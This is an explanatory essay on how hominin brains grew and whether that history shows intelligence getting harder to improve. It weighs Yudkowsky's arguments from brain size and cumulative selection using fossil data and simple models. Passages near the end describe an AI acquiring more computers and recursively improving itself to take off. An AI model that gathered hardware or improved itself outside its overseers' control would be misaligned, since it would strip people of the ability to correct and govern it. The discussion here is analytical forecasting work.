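# What human brain evolution says about the limits of intelligence

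## How the human brain grew, and what the dispute is about

Over the last three to four million years, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size. This growth occurred among the hominins, all the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, and biologists have argued about its causes since Darwin. It also interests some people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI), because the way evolution raised intelligence from roughly an ape's level to a human's may help show whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it increases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, takes this history as evidence that it did not get harder. Others who look at the same skulls credit sheer brain size or culture, or conclude that brains reached a limit.

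### What the skulls show

Brains rot, so researchers estimate their size from surviving skulls, whose inner space closely matches the brain that once filled it. They measure this space, the cranial capacity, by scanning the skull or by making a cast of the space and measuring how much water the cast displaces. Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026) note in *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* that in primates the volume in millilitres is almost the same number as the brain's mass in grams.

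Most of the figures below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023), which collects measurements for about twenty hominin species. The figures for *Homo naledi* come from Cofran and colleagues, and the dates for *Homo floresiensis* come from *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* (Kaifu, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024).

| Species | When it lived | Mean cranial capacity (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
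|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 | – | – |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, the oldest candidate hominin | about 7 million years ago | 360–370 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, an australopith | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | about 2–1.5 million years ago | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | about 1.3 million–110,000 years ago | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
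| *Homo heidelbergensis* | about 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | at least 175,000–40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | before about 10,000 years ago | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* | today | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000–241,000 years ago | – | 465–610 | 3 reconstructions |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–60,000 years ago | 426 | – | 1 |

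These numbers are less certain than they look. For several species they rest on a handful of broken skulls, and the results depend on the measurement method. Tattersall and colleagues mention a skull from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by digital scan. Another compilation, in *Neuron-based heredity and human evolution*, puts the Neanderthal mean at 1,475 ml. Experts also disagree about which fossils belong to which species. Tattersall and colleagues date the start of *Homo sapiens* to about 230,000 years ago, while *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence* dates it to 315,000 years ago because it counts some Moroccan skulls as *Homo sapiens*.

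Some texts say that the brain tripled and others that it quadrupled, and the difference is mostly a matter of where they start and stop. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, start from the australopiths, the small-brained upright walkers of whom "Lucy" is the best-known specimen, and get a tripling; 446 ml to today's 1,330 ml is a factor of 3.0. Tattersall and colleagues start from the earliest hominins, at about 350 ml, and stop at the Ice Age peak of 1,499 ml, which gives a little over four. Starting from the living chimpanzee gives 3.3 for people today and 3.7 for people of the Ice Age, and the second of these rounds to four. (Chimpanzees are cousins and not ancestors, so this is only a rough stand-in for the real starting point.)

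These factors don't account for the growth of the body. Encephalization, the growth of the brain relative to the body, was smaller. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles put the australopith brain at about twice the size expected for its body, and the human brain at over five times.

The growth was also uneven. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. In that series, brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew again until almost the end of the Ice Age. After that, brains shrank somewhat. Tattersall and colleagues think most of the increases came with new species. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues,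 2024) finds instead that brains grew within species, and faster in the later ones.

Two species do not fit the trend. *Homo naledi*, from southern Africa, had a brain about the size of an australopith's at a time when other hominins had brains of well over 1,000 ml. Yet casts of its skulls show frontal lobe folds that resemble the human pattern, which is a reason not to infer ability from volume alone. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. Some researchers thought the best skull came from a diseased modern human, and *Homo floresiensis Contextualized* lists the proposed diagnoses, including microcephaly. This explanation has become hard to believe since Kaifu and colleagues described an even smaller adult arm bone, about 700,000 years old, from another site on the island. They think the species most likely descends from early Asian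 *Homo erectus*. If so, its brain shrank by about half, from around 900 ml. Tattersall and colleagues disagree, and would not place the species in the genus *Homo*.

### How selection moves an average

Natural selection changes a measurable trait when individuals who differ in the trait also differ in how many surviving offspring they have, and when the offspring inherit part of the difference. The breeder's equation puts this into numbers:

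R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the parents, weighted by their number of offspring, minus the average of the whole population before selection. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that parents reliably pass on, from 0 to 1. The response, R, is the change in the average trait value from one generation to the next.

Suppose an invented population has an average cranial capacity of 1,000 ml. People with larger brains have slightly more children, so the parents of the next generation average 1,010 ml. S is therefore 10 ml. If h² is 0.4, then R is 0.4 × 10 = 4 ml, and the next generation averages 1,004 ml. The other 6 ml of the parents' advantage came from good food, luck in development and other things that children do not inherit.

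At four millilitres per generation, a brain of 450 ml would reach 1,350 ml in 225 generations, or less than 6,000 years. Hominins took about three million years. Gingerich puts the long-term rate at about 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. One standard deviation in his calculation is about a tenth of the brain's volume, so a brain of 1,000 ml would grow by roughly 0.01 ml per generation. With the same heritability of 0.4, parents would have needed to exceed the average by only about 0.03 ml.

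Selection may at times have been stronger than that. Gingerich also infers that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is over a thousand times the long-term rate and about the same as biologists see in living populations, so most of these changes must have cancelled out. The comparison suggests that brains could have grown far faster than they did, so the slow average pace cannot by itself show that larger brains were hard to produce. Either larger brains brought no benefit most of the time, or their drawbacks offset the benefit.

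The equation has no term for how hard it is to find improvements in intelligence. If they become harder to find, that could lower h², because fewer of the genetic differences between people make anyone more intelligent, or lower S, because the remaining improvements are too small to affect how many children anyone has. But S can also be low because intelligence is of no use where the population lives. And drift, meaning change through chance alone, can change an average without selection.

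### Two links between brains and offspring

A larger brain can spread by way of intelligence only if two links hold. The first runs from the brain to ability. Its strength is the cognitive return: the gain in problem-solving ability from a larger brain, from more selection, or from better neural software, which means how a brain is wired and what procedures it runs, as distinct from its size. The second link runs from ability to surviving offspring, and its strength is the fitness return. (One can also speak of the fitness return to brain size, which depends on both links and on what the extra tissue costs to feed.)

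One of these returns can be high while the other is low. Suppose two students are preparing for an exam, and employers look only at who passed. The first gains ten marks from every evening of study, but she is already well above the pass mark, so the extra marks get her nothing. The second gains only one mark an evening, but he is one mark short of passing, so one more evening gets him the job. Study had a higher return in marks for the first student but a higher return in jobs for the second. Someone who knew only how many evenings each student chose to study would learn very little about how hard the subject was.

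The fossil record shows how much the human brain grew, but researchers have to guess what benefits the growth brought. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe a computer model that shows how wrong the guess can be. In the model, a brain spends energy on learning and remembering skills, and once learning levels off, an adult's skill is proportional to the mass of her brain. Skills help her get food, but the more she already knows, the less each further skill adds to her intake. Brain size is therefore strongly linked to ability, but it has no direct effect on fitness, because fertility depends only on the amount of ripening egg follicles in her ovaries and survival is constant.

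Brains in the model nevertheless grow from australopith to human size, because the genes that lead to more follicles also lead to larger brains. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) attributes this link to a challenging environment and, apparently, to cumulative culture. The model is a limited guide to the actual history, because the modellers chose some settings to match known brain and body sizes, and the paths for *Homo habilis* and its African successor *Homo ergaster* fluctuate in ways they call unrealistic. It is still a working example of brains tripling in size without selection for brain size itself.

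The first link is also uncertain. Stone tools appear in the record well before brains began to grow. Average cranial capacity also fell by about 11 percent between the late Ice Age and today, though nobody thinks people lost their ability to solve problems over that period. Tattersall and colleagues attribute the fall to a change in how the brain processes information. They argue that language made symbolic thinking possible, and that this way of thinking produced better results with less brain tissue.

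### What the record should look like if intelligence got harder

Suppose that intelligence became steadily harder to improve as hominins became cleverer. In the simplest case everything else stays the same, so a given gain in ability always leads to the same number of extra children, and a millilitre of brain always needs the same amount of food. Each added millilitre then brings a smaller gain than the one before it. Brains should grow quickly at first, then more slowly, and stop growing when the benefit of another millilitre no longer outweighs the burden of finding the extra food.

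Brains hardly grew for more than a million years at the start of Gingerich's series, and one of the two periods of growth came near the end. So far, this favours the view that improvement did not get harder.

But everything else probably did not stay the same. If tools, hunting or life in larger groups gave clever individuals more ways to benefit from their intelligence, the fitness return rose, and brains could have grown faster even while each gain in ability took more brain tissue. Better food would have had a similar effect by making it easier to meet the brain's energy needs. Falling cognitive returns might even produce bigger brains for a while, because the same improvement would take more tissue.

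The relative size of the increases also depends on whether they are measured in millilitres or percentages. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, sorts 193 fossils into three groups, with means of 454 ml for hominins before *Homo*, 1,012 ml for earlier *Homo*, and 1,443 ml for Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. The second increase is nearly as large as the first in millilitres (431 against 558), but only about a third as large in percentage terms (43 percent against 123). Which comparison better reflects the change in intelligence depends on how intelligence scales with brain size, which cannot be determined from the skulls.

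The rival answers fill these gaps in different ways:

- Neural software improved, which made each extra millilitre of brain more useful, so the growth of the brain is itself a sign that returns were rising.
- Hominins went on getting cleverer under continued selection, and nothing suggests that the later gains took more selection than the earlier ones.
- A human brain is a primate brain made larger, and its size explains most of what sets humans apart.
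- Humans pulled ahead through cumulative culture (knowledge that grows over generations because people learn from one another and add to it) and through a change in what selection rewarded, a view that can draw on the long mutual influence of tools and bodies that Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, reviews.
- Brains stopped growing because they had reached a limit, for which some point to the size of Neanderthal brains.

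### A limit on brains and a limit on minds

"Limit" can mean two things here, and much of the argument about AI depends on which one is meant. A limit on brains comes from what brains are made of and how animals get them. Neurons need a lot of energy and pass signals slowly, a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a child with a large brain takes many years to grow up. A hardness limit is a level of intelligence beyond which further gains become prohibitively difficult for any design process, including evolution and engineering, in any material.

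Flight offers a comparison. The heaviest birds that fly today weigh around 20 kilograms, and a loaded airliner weighs several hundred tonnes. Muscle and feathers limit how heavy a flying bird can be, but people could learn almost nothing from that limit about how heavy a flying machine could be. However, no engineer will build an aircraft that flies faster than light, because that limit applies whatever the aircraft is made of.

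Brains could have stopped growing because of either kind of limit, or because extra ability no longer led to more children. The kind of limit matters a great deal for machines, because a computer does not have to be born and can draw on a power station. It could therefore pass a limit that applies only to brains, but a hardness limit would stop it too.

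## The argument from brain size: better neural software made larger brains worth their cost

Hominin brains grew for a long time before they stopped, and Yudkowsky (2013) draws one of his arguments about machines from that growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about how much a mind would gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. The question goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design an even more intelligent one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Whether it would happen depends on how much each round of redesign improves the machine. In Yudkowsky's most pessimistic case, the "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work. Ten times the work yields one step of improvement, a hundred times the work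 yields two, and the improvement soon dies out.

Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he thinks most of the difference between the two species is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that it lies in the neural software. He argues that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn an australopith into a human, hominins would have evolved into humans much sooner.

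The breeder's equation supports his point about speed, since even mild selection could have tripled brain size far sooner. But a larger brain also needs more energy. If food was short, hominins would have waited a very long time for a way to feed the extra tissue, even if enlargement was all it took to make a human. The slow pace therefore fits a shortage of good neural software and a shortage of energy about equally well.

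He does draw one modest conclusion directly from the fourfold increase in brain size. Some people argue that machines will need exponentially more hardware for each equal gain in ability, and he replies that hominins did not need a brain a hundred times larger. He admits this "may not sound like much". It is hard to say how much his reply refutes, because nobody has a scale of ability that runs from australopiths to humans. If each doubling of brain size added an equal step in ability, as in the fizzle, a fourfold increase would add two steps, and those might account for the whole difference between australopiths and humans.

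### A body on an energy budget

The main argument is about how a body divides its energy. Cells run on a molecule called ATP, and a unit of ATP can go to the brain, the immune system or any other organ. If one more unit would give an animal 0.02 extra surviving offspring when used in the immune system but only 0.01 when used in the brain, animals whose genes move a unit from brain to immune system will leave slightly more offspring, and those genes will spread. Each unit moved makes the next one less useful to the immune system and a greater loss to the brain. The shift stops when one more unit would add the same number of surviving offspring in either organ.

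This assumes that the species has had time to evolve close to the best division. That seems reasonable for brain size, because populations evolving at the generation-to-generation rates Gingerich inferred could have kept up with a best size that changed slowly.

The argument also assumes diminishing returns from the start. If each added gram of brain helped as much as the gram before it, and its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, selection would keep enlarging the brain until something else stopped it. Brain size stabilizes because, with the current neural software, the next gram helps less than the last. So brain growth cannot show that returns on brain tissue did not diminish. Yudkowsky asks how the best brain size changed when the software improved.

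The human brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that rewires it to do the same thinking on 19 percent. The saved energy might go to other organs, and the brain would shrink. It might instead stay in the brain and support about 5 percent more thinking. Or the rewired brain might be such a good use of energy that selection favors enlarging it, leaving less energy for other organs than before the mutation.

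He describes two situations in which the brain should shrink. In one, more ability no longer improves fitness. Someone whose rooms are already as bright as she likes will spend less on lighting when light bulbs become more efficient. Similarly, a hunter who already outwits every deer gains nothing from outwitting them by more, so a more efficient brain should evolve to be smaller.

In the other, the cognitive return on more neurons has run out. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a cook making meals of one bun and one hot dog. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and the third three. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, 9 for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs. If the buns then took no work, the cook would save 9 units but still couldn't make a tenth meal with 54, because ten hot dogs take 55. A brain could be in the same position if one part of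 it scaled very badly and held back everything else. Better software elsewhere would free a lot of tissue, but that tissue would be nearly useless for further thinking.

Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominin brains that hominins still had a good deal to gain from more ability, and that larger brains still added a good deal to that ability.

### Cheap light and larger brains

Yudkowsky compares this with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Yudkowsky's example is a new lamp that needs half the electricity for the same light. A household that already had all the light it wanted will halve its spending on lighting, but one that had too little may add more lamps, and if it ends up with more than twice as much light as before, its bill will rise.

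In his account, the hominin brain was like the gloomy household. Better wiring got more thinking out of each unit of energy, and more thinking was still worth having, so the brain used more energy. As with the household, the brain grows only if total thinking rises by a larger proportion than efficiency does.

When Yudkowsky announced the report on LessWrong, an online forum he founded, he wrote that brain growth is evidence that the marginal fitness return on brain size rose, "presumably due to improved brain wiring algorithms", and is not direct evidence of how much ability a larger brain gives. His "presumably" is more cautious than the report's claim that some improvements in neural software "must" have raised the return. The brain's energy use could have risen for other reasons, such as energy becoming easier to obtain, even if neural software had not improved.

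### How strong a conclusion the growth allows

Yudkowsky does not put the argument into equations. The following model is invented for illustration and comes from neither his report nor any other source, but it shows which assumptions carry the weight:

fitness = f(aB) − cB

B is the size of the brain. The efficiency of its neural software is a, so aB is the amount of thinking it does. The function f turns thinking into surviving offspring, and c is the number of offspring an animal gives up for each unit of brain. At the best size, one more unit of brain adds exactly what it costs:

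a × f′(aB) = c

Here f′ is the slope of f, the value of a little more thinking. Better software raises the left-hand side because each unit of brain does more thinking, but also lowers it because the animal now does more thinking in total, so a little more is worth less. The brain grows if the first effect is larger, which happens when a 1 percent rise in total thinking lowers f′ by less than 1 percent.

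Three curves show the possibilities. All of them have diminishing returns, and they differ in how quickly the returns fall.

| Shape of f | Best brain size | If software becomes four times as efficient | If the cost halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of aB | a/(4c²) | 4 times as large | 4 times as large |
| Logarithm of aB | 1/c | no change | 2 times as large |
| Saturating, 1 − exp(−aB), starting at a = 2 and c = 1 | ln(a/c)/a | 0.75 times as large | 2 times as large |

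If the value of thinking grows as the square root of the amount done, the value of further thinking falls slowly and the brain grows in proportion to its efficiency. If it grows as the logarithm, each improvement lets the same brain do more thinking but reduces the value of further thinking by the same factor. The brain then stays the same size, and skulls alone would not show the improvement.

The saturating curve levels off, like the light in a room that is nearly bright enough. With c = 1, the best brain size rises from 0.35 at a = 2 to 0.37 at a = 2.7, and then falls to 0.23 at a = 10. Past the peak, better software means smaller brains. (Tattersall and colleagues explain the shrinking of brains since the Ice Age in roughly this way.)

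Yudkowsky's mutation raises a by about 5 percent. If the whole body used 100 units of energy and the brain 20 of them, the best brain would now use about 21 units with the square root, 20 with the logarithm, and 19.4 with the saturating curve at a = 10. So if the cost of a brain stayed the same and better software caused the growth, hominins were on a curve whose returns fell more slowly than the logarithm's. This rules out the hunter who has nothing left to gain, but returns could still have diminished at every brain size.

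It also applies only to the range that hominins crossed. On the saturating curve, a brain can also quadruple in size if its software is at first barely good enough to justify the energy it uses. The best size rises from 0.09 at a = 1.1 to 0.37 at a = 2.7, where it stops growing. An observer who stopped measuring there would have seen only strong growth.

We can learn very little from the size of the increase about how much the software improved, because the answer depends on f. If f is the square root of aB, a fourfold increase in brain size requires a fourfold increase in software efficiency. If f is aB to the power 0.8, a 41 percent improvement is enough. If f is the fifth root of aB, the software has to become 256 times as efficient. Yudkowsky thinks we can infer very little about these quantities from the history, particularly about how much a larger brain would achieve with the same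 software. He is also unsure whether the fourfold increase implies any limit on what larger brains could do. Difficult births could have kept heads from growing to three times their present size even if such heads would have held superintelligent brains.

### Better food would do the same

The last column of the table shows the main problem for the argument. When the cost of brain tissue falls and the software stays the same, the best brain size rises on all three curves, including the one on which better software shrinks the brain. On the square-root curve, halving the cost makes the best brain size four times as large. The saturating curve needs a larger change for the same increase. Starting from a = 2 and c = 1, the cost has to fall to one eighth.

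Meat and cooked food provide more energy than raw plants do, with less chewing and digestion. A hominin that ate better would have given up fewer offspring to feed a brain of a given size. A steadier food supply could also have reduced this loss, even if people ate no more on average, because a brain that can be fed in a good year can be fatal in a famine. PsyPost's *evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs and survival* describes a study in which Jeffrey Stibel examined whether growing brains put early humans at risk of extinction.

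Large brains may also save some energy through their design. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, for example, neurons in a larger brain can fire less often because each signal implicitly carries more information when more pathways connect the cells. In the same article, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian argues that adding brain cells very probably brings diminishing returns. The growth of hominin brains is consistent with this, because square-root returns also diminish and still give a fourfold brain.

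In the model, doubling what every bit of thinking is worth in surviving offspring changes the best brain size exactly as halving the cost does, because only the ratio of the two matters. So the skulls alone cannot separate better software from cheaper food or from a way of life that rewarded intelligence more, and all three may have contributed. With the square root, software twice as efficient and a cost 29 percent lower would together be enough for a fourfold brain. (Nor can they rule out growth without selection for size, as in González-Forero's model.)

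Neural software very likely improved at least somewhat over several million years, as Yudkowsky could point out. But his argument requires that this improvement caused brains to grow, and he supports that mainly by claiming that enlargement alone would have been quick. If the brain's energy needs limited its growth, enlargement alone would have been slow too.

### Ability and offspring again

Applying the argument to machines raises another difficulty. In the model, f covers every step from thinking to offspring, so it combines the cognitive return and the fitness return. Yudkowsky recognizes the two steps, and mentions that John von Neumann, his example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. He still concludes that both returns were significant, but brain growth only requires that the two together were large enough.

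Suppose that ability rises with the logarithm of aB, as in the fizzle, so that each equal gain in ability requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. Suppose also that the benefit to fitness grows exponentially with ability, multiplying by about 1.65 for each added unit. That could happen if a slightly cleverer individual usually won a contest in which the winner took most of the food or the mates. The benefit to fitness would then rise with the square root of aB, as before. A fourfold gain in efficiency would again make brains four times as large, even though each further gain in ability took more resources than the last. An engineer who wanted ability for its own sake would still get only logarithmic returns.

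The error can also go in the other direction. In a LessWrong discussion, *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, one participant expects that evolution would have increased human intelligence until it met diminishing returns. Another replies that an individual might do better to save the calories and rely on the group's intelligence. If one person works out how to remove the poison from a root, everybody nearby can eat it, but only the inventor had to feed the brain that worked it out. The individual would then gain less fitness than the idea was worth, and brains would stay smaller than their cognitive benefits alone would justify. In that case, Yudkowsky's evidence would understate what more intelligence can do.

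Yudkowsky does not expect to learn much about the cognitive return on larger brains from measuring living people, because factors such as childhood nutrition could affect both brain size and test scores.

### When hardware and software help each other

Yudkowsky thinks better software makes a larger brain worth having, and a larger brain also makes better software worth more. He compares this to a company deciding whether to pay a million dollars for an innovation that improves all its processes by 1 percent. The purchase would be terrible for a company worth ten million dollars but great for one worth a billion.

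In evolution, the difference can decide whether an improvement happens at all. A mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread through a population and has half the chance of spreading at all. Yudkowsky imagines hominins with brains the size of a spider's, in which an improvement in wiring would run on so little tissue that it would hardly affect survival. He argues that if every step on the way to human intelligence had a thousandth of its actual advantage, the steps would never have happened, because chance eliminates nearly all mutations whose advantage is that small.

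The model supports his argument under a condition that he does not state. A larger brain makes better software more valuable, and better software makes a larger brain worth having, exactly when the value of further thinking falls more slowly than it would if total value grew as the logarithm of the amount of thinking. If value grows as the square root, then once efficiency has risen fourfold and the brain has grown to match, the next 1 percent improvement in efficiency is worth four times as much as it was at the start. Far along the saturating curve, a larger brain makes better software less valuable, because the brain already does most of the useful thinking.

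Where the condition holds, brain growth can reinforce itself, because better wiring favours a larger brain, and a larger brain makes more improvements in wiring worth having. Yudkowsky says that we usually expect such loops to die down, but that the continued growth of hominin brains makes it possible that one played a significant part. Barras (2024), in New Scientist, describes a similar process, in which brains first grew by an evolutionary accident and the consequences then made the growth spiral. The fossils don't help much in deciding whether such a loop occurred. The long pauses in Gingerich's series are odd for a loop that kept reinforcing itself, though a shortage of food could have interrupted it.

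The loop also needs a supply of useful mutations. It makes each improvement in software more valuable but no easier to find, so it would slow down if useful mutations became rarer faster than their value rose. We cannot tell from brain size whether this happened, because skulls show neither which improvements spread nor how many mutations arose for each one that did.

Yudkowsky infers from this that large gains in machine ability might need only moderately more hardware. An AI could then rent or buy existing computers instead of waiting for better chips. He also considers a more abrupt possibility, in which an AI that can already improve itself a little is run on vastly more computers. Its self-improvement might then become self-sustaining, as a nuclear pile does when someone adds enough identical uranium bricks. He sees hardly any way to estimate how likely that is, and says he knows relatively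 little about returns on size in general.

### A larger share for size

Yudkowsky puts more emphasis on size in a recent account, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an undated online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The supplement does not repeat the argument about energy and marginal returns. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the main anatomical difference between humans and chimpanzees is that human brains are three or four times larger, and they call the human brain a "slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". They think small, steady increases in size and quality took our ancestors past at least one threshold, beyond which a modest change in the brain led to an enormous change in what the species could do.

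This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 view that most of the difference was algorithmic. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since the newer one is about anatomy and allows for some differences in wiring, but "slightly upgraded" implies a much smaller algorithmic change than the 2013 view does. If size accounts for most of the difference, easier access to energy becomes a better explanation of the growth in brain size, and the Jevons comparison explains less.

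Developments in AI between the two texts may partly explain the change, although Yudkowsky and Soares do not say so. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI had mostly come from software, and that predicting AI from the growth of computing power seemed pointless to him. According to the supplement, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate, had about 1.8 trillion, an increase of about a thousandfold in four years. Those models also depended on an architecture that researchers invented in 2017. Better software came first, and companies then found it worthwhile to buy far more hardware, so the models may be a better example of the Jevons paradox than hominins are. For AI, dated papers and parameter counts show the order of events.

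Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody knows which change in the brain took humans over the threshold. They say an AI three or four times larger than today's might be enough to cross it, or it might take an entirely different architecture and a decade of research.

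## The argument from cumulative selection: improvement did not get harder

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky also claims that hominins show no sign of diminishing cognitive returns to cumulative selection, the total selection a trait has undergone over many generations. If each gain in intelligence had needed much more selection than the one before it, the later stages of hominin evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, and he thinks they did not. This argument does not depend on how a body divides its energy.

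### How long the stages took

Yudkowsky allows about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If returns had fallen steeply, the later stage might have taken ten times as long as the earlier one, but it took less time. His earlier interval looks too long if we start from *Australopithecus afarensis*, which appeared about 3.9 million years ago. Each stage then took about two million years, which is still far from a tenfold slowdown.

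He anticipates the objection that these species are just three named markers in the fossil record, and that the time between them means little unless we know how much intelligence improved in each interval. He admits that his answer is hand-waving. He points to throat shapes (which bear on speech), preserved tools and campfires, and says that they "just sort of look linear" over time, or perhaps somewhat faster than linear. He thinks the same of the chart of brain sizes. But nobody knows how to compare the intelligence needed to make a stone axe with that needed to make a campfire, and the trend in brain size looks different depending on whether growth is measured in millilitres or percentages. The timing makes a drastic slowdown unlikely, but evidence this rough could easily hide a moderate one, in which each equal gain took twice as much selection as the last.

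### Why no other species caught up

Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had fallen sharply, species with much less selection on their intelligence should be fairly close behind the leader. For example, suppose that ability rises by one step each time cumulative selection increases tenfold. A species with 1,000 units of selection would be at step three, and a species with 100 units would be at step two. The second species would have two thirds of the first's ability after a tenth of the selection.

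His example is language. If syntax was far harder to evolve than protolanguage (speech without complex grammar), then chimpanzees should have had time to evolve protolanguage while hominins were still evolving syntax. He compares this with poison, which millions of species have, though none is far ahead of all the others.

One problem is that other large-brained hominins existed until recently. About 150,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the planet with Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, and with late *Homo erectus*, whose brains were more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. Only one of these species is left, but that may reflect how the others died out, and it is little evidence of how hard their brains were to evolve. Still, these hominins inherited much of their brain size from shared ancestors, whereas chimpanzees would have had to catch up from far behind, and they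 have not.

But chimpanzees are a fair test only if selection kept favouring intelligence in them too. Yudkowsky himself thinks selection on brains probably became much stronger in hominins. If hominins had a thousand times as much selection, chimpanzees would be three steps behind even in the example above, where returns diminish steeply. The more selection intensified in our ancestors, the less we can infer from the absence of rivals. Unlike a slightly more poisonous frog, a species that gets language first can also take its rivals' land and food.

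### Stronger selection on brains

Total selection within a species is limited, but it can concentrate on one trait at the expense of others. Yudkowsky writes that the better brain is much more likely to decide a contest between humans than one between scorpions, where armour may decide the outcome. The more hominins did with their brains, the more their differences in intelligence would have affected who had children. In an earlier essay, *cascades cycles insight*, he wrote that natural selection did not speed up during hominin evolution. Both claims can be true if total selection stayed about the same while a growing share of it acted on brains.

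Stronger selection on brains would explain the apparent speed-up in hominin progress, if it was real, without any increase in the benefit of each mutation. If selection on brains doubled and each unit of selection brought the same gain as before, brains would evolve twice as fast.

But stronger selection can also hide falling returns. If selection on brains grew tenfold while the gain from each unit of selection fell by half, brains would still evolve five times faster. Yudkowsky himself considers an extreme version in which selection on brains has been a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*, so that the step to *Homo sapiens* took as much selection as all the evolution of brains before it. He replies with an argument from population genetics.

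### How quickly one mutation can follow another

A new mutation starts in a single individual. Suppose its carriers leave 1 + s times as many surviving offspring as everyone else, so that s = 0.03 means an advantage of 3 percent. Even a helpful mutation usually disappears, because its first few carriers may happen to leave no offspring. If q is the chance that the line of one carrier never dies out, and the number of offspring varies at random in the simplest way, then

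1 − q = exp(−(1 + s)q)

For small s, the solution is close to q = 2s. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage therefore has about a 6 percent chance of fixing, or spreading to the whole population.

If a beneficial mutation does spread, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation, where s is the mutation's fitness advantage. In a population of N, the ratio has to rise from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N², which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, uses the example of a population of 500,000 and an advantage of 3 percent, which gives 875 generations.

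At 25 years a generation, five million years contain 200,000 generations. The table shows how many mutations could fix in that time if they fixed one at a time. The last column assumes that their advantages multiply.

| Advantage of each mutation | Chance of fixing | Generations to fix | Steps in five million years | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | about 230 | about 900-fold |
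| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | about 23 | about 7% |

If the advantage is a tenth as large, each step adds less and there is time for only a tenth as many steps, so the total falls by more than a factor of ten.

Some steps do have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose that mutation B gives an advantage of 5 percent, but only to individuals who also carry mutation A. While A is present in 1 percent of the population, B helps only one in a hundred of its carriers, so its average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of fixing is 0.1 percent. Once everyone has A, the chance is 10 percent. A mutation that depends on both A and B has to wait longer still. But B need not wait until everyone has A. It gets half its advantage when half the population has A, which happens about halfway through A's spread, so the true maximum could be nearly twice the number in the table.

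Mutations that do not depend on each other can spread at the same time. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even though selection on them may have been intense. Stronger selection could have improved many separate features at once, but a few hundred thousand generations were not enough to build a complicated new organ whose parts all depend on one another.

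Because mutations with tiny advantages hardly ever spread, he also concludes that each mutation that does spread must bring at least some minimum benefit. So if geneticists discovered enormous selection on hominin brains, he thinks we should infer that humans are vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees, rather than that a great deal of selection produced very little improvement. He applies this reasoning even to a claim that human genetic change has sped up a hundredfold since farming began, though he notes that much of that change may have affected skin colour or the digestion of milk and wheat.

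The bound is not absolute. In a LessWrong discussion, *seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways*, a commenter gives a fuller formula for the chance of fixing:

(1 − exp(−2s)) / (1 − exp(−4Ns))

As a mutation's selective advantage s approaches zero, its probability of fixing approaches 1/(2N), where N is the population size. This is one in a million for a population of 500,000. Some useless mutations therefore fix by chance, but too few of any particular kind to build a better brain.

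### Offspring and ability

The formulas contain no measure of intelligence, so the selection coefficient s combines how much ability a mutation adds with how much that ability increases the number of offspring. Brain growth combines the same two effects. If a later mutation adds a quarter as much ability as an earlier one, but each point of ability now adds four times as many offspring, the two mutations have the same chance of fixing and spread at the same speed.

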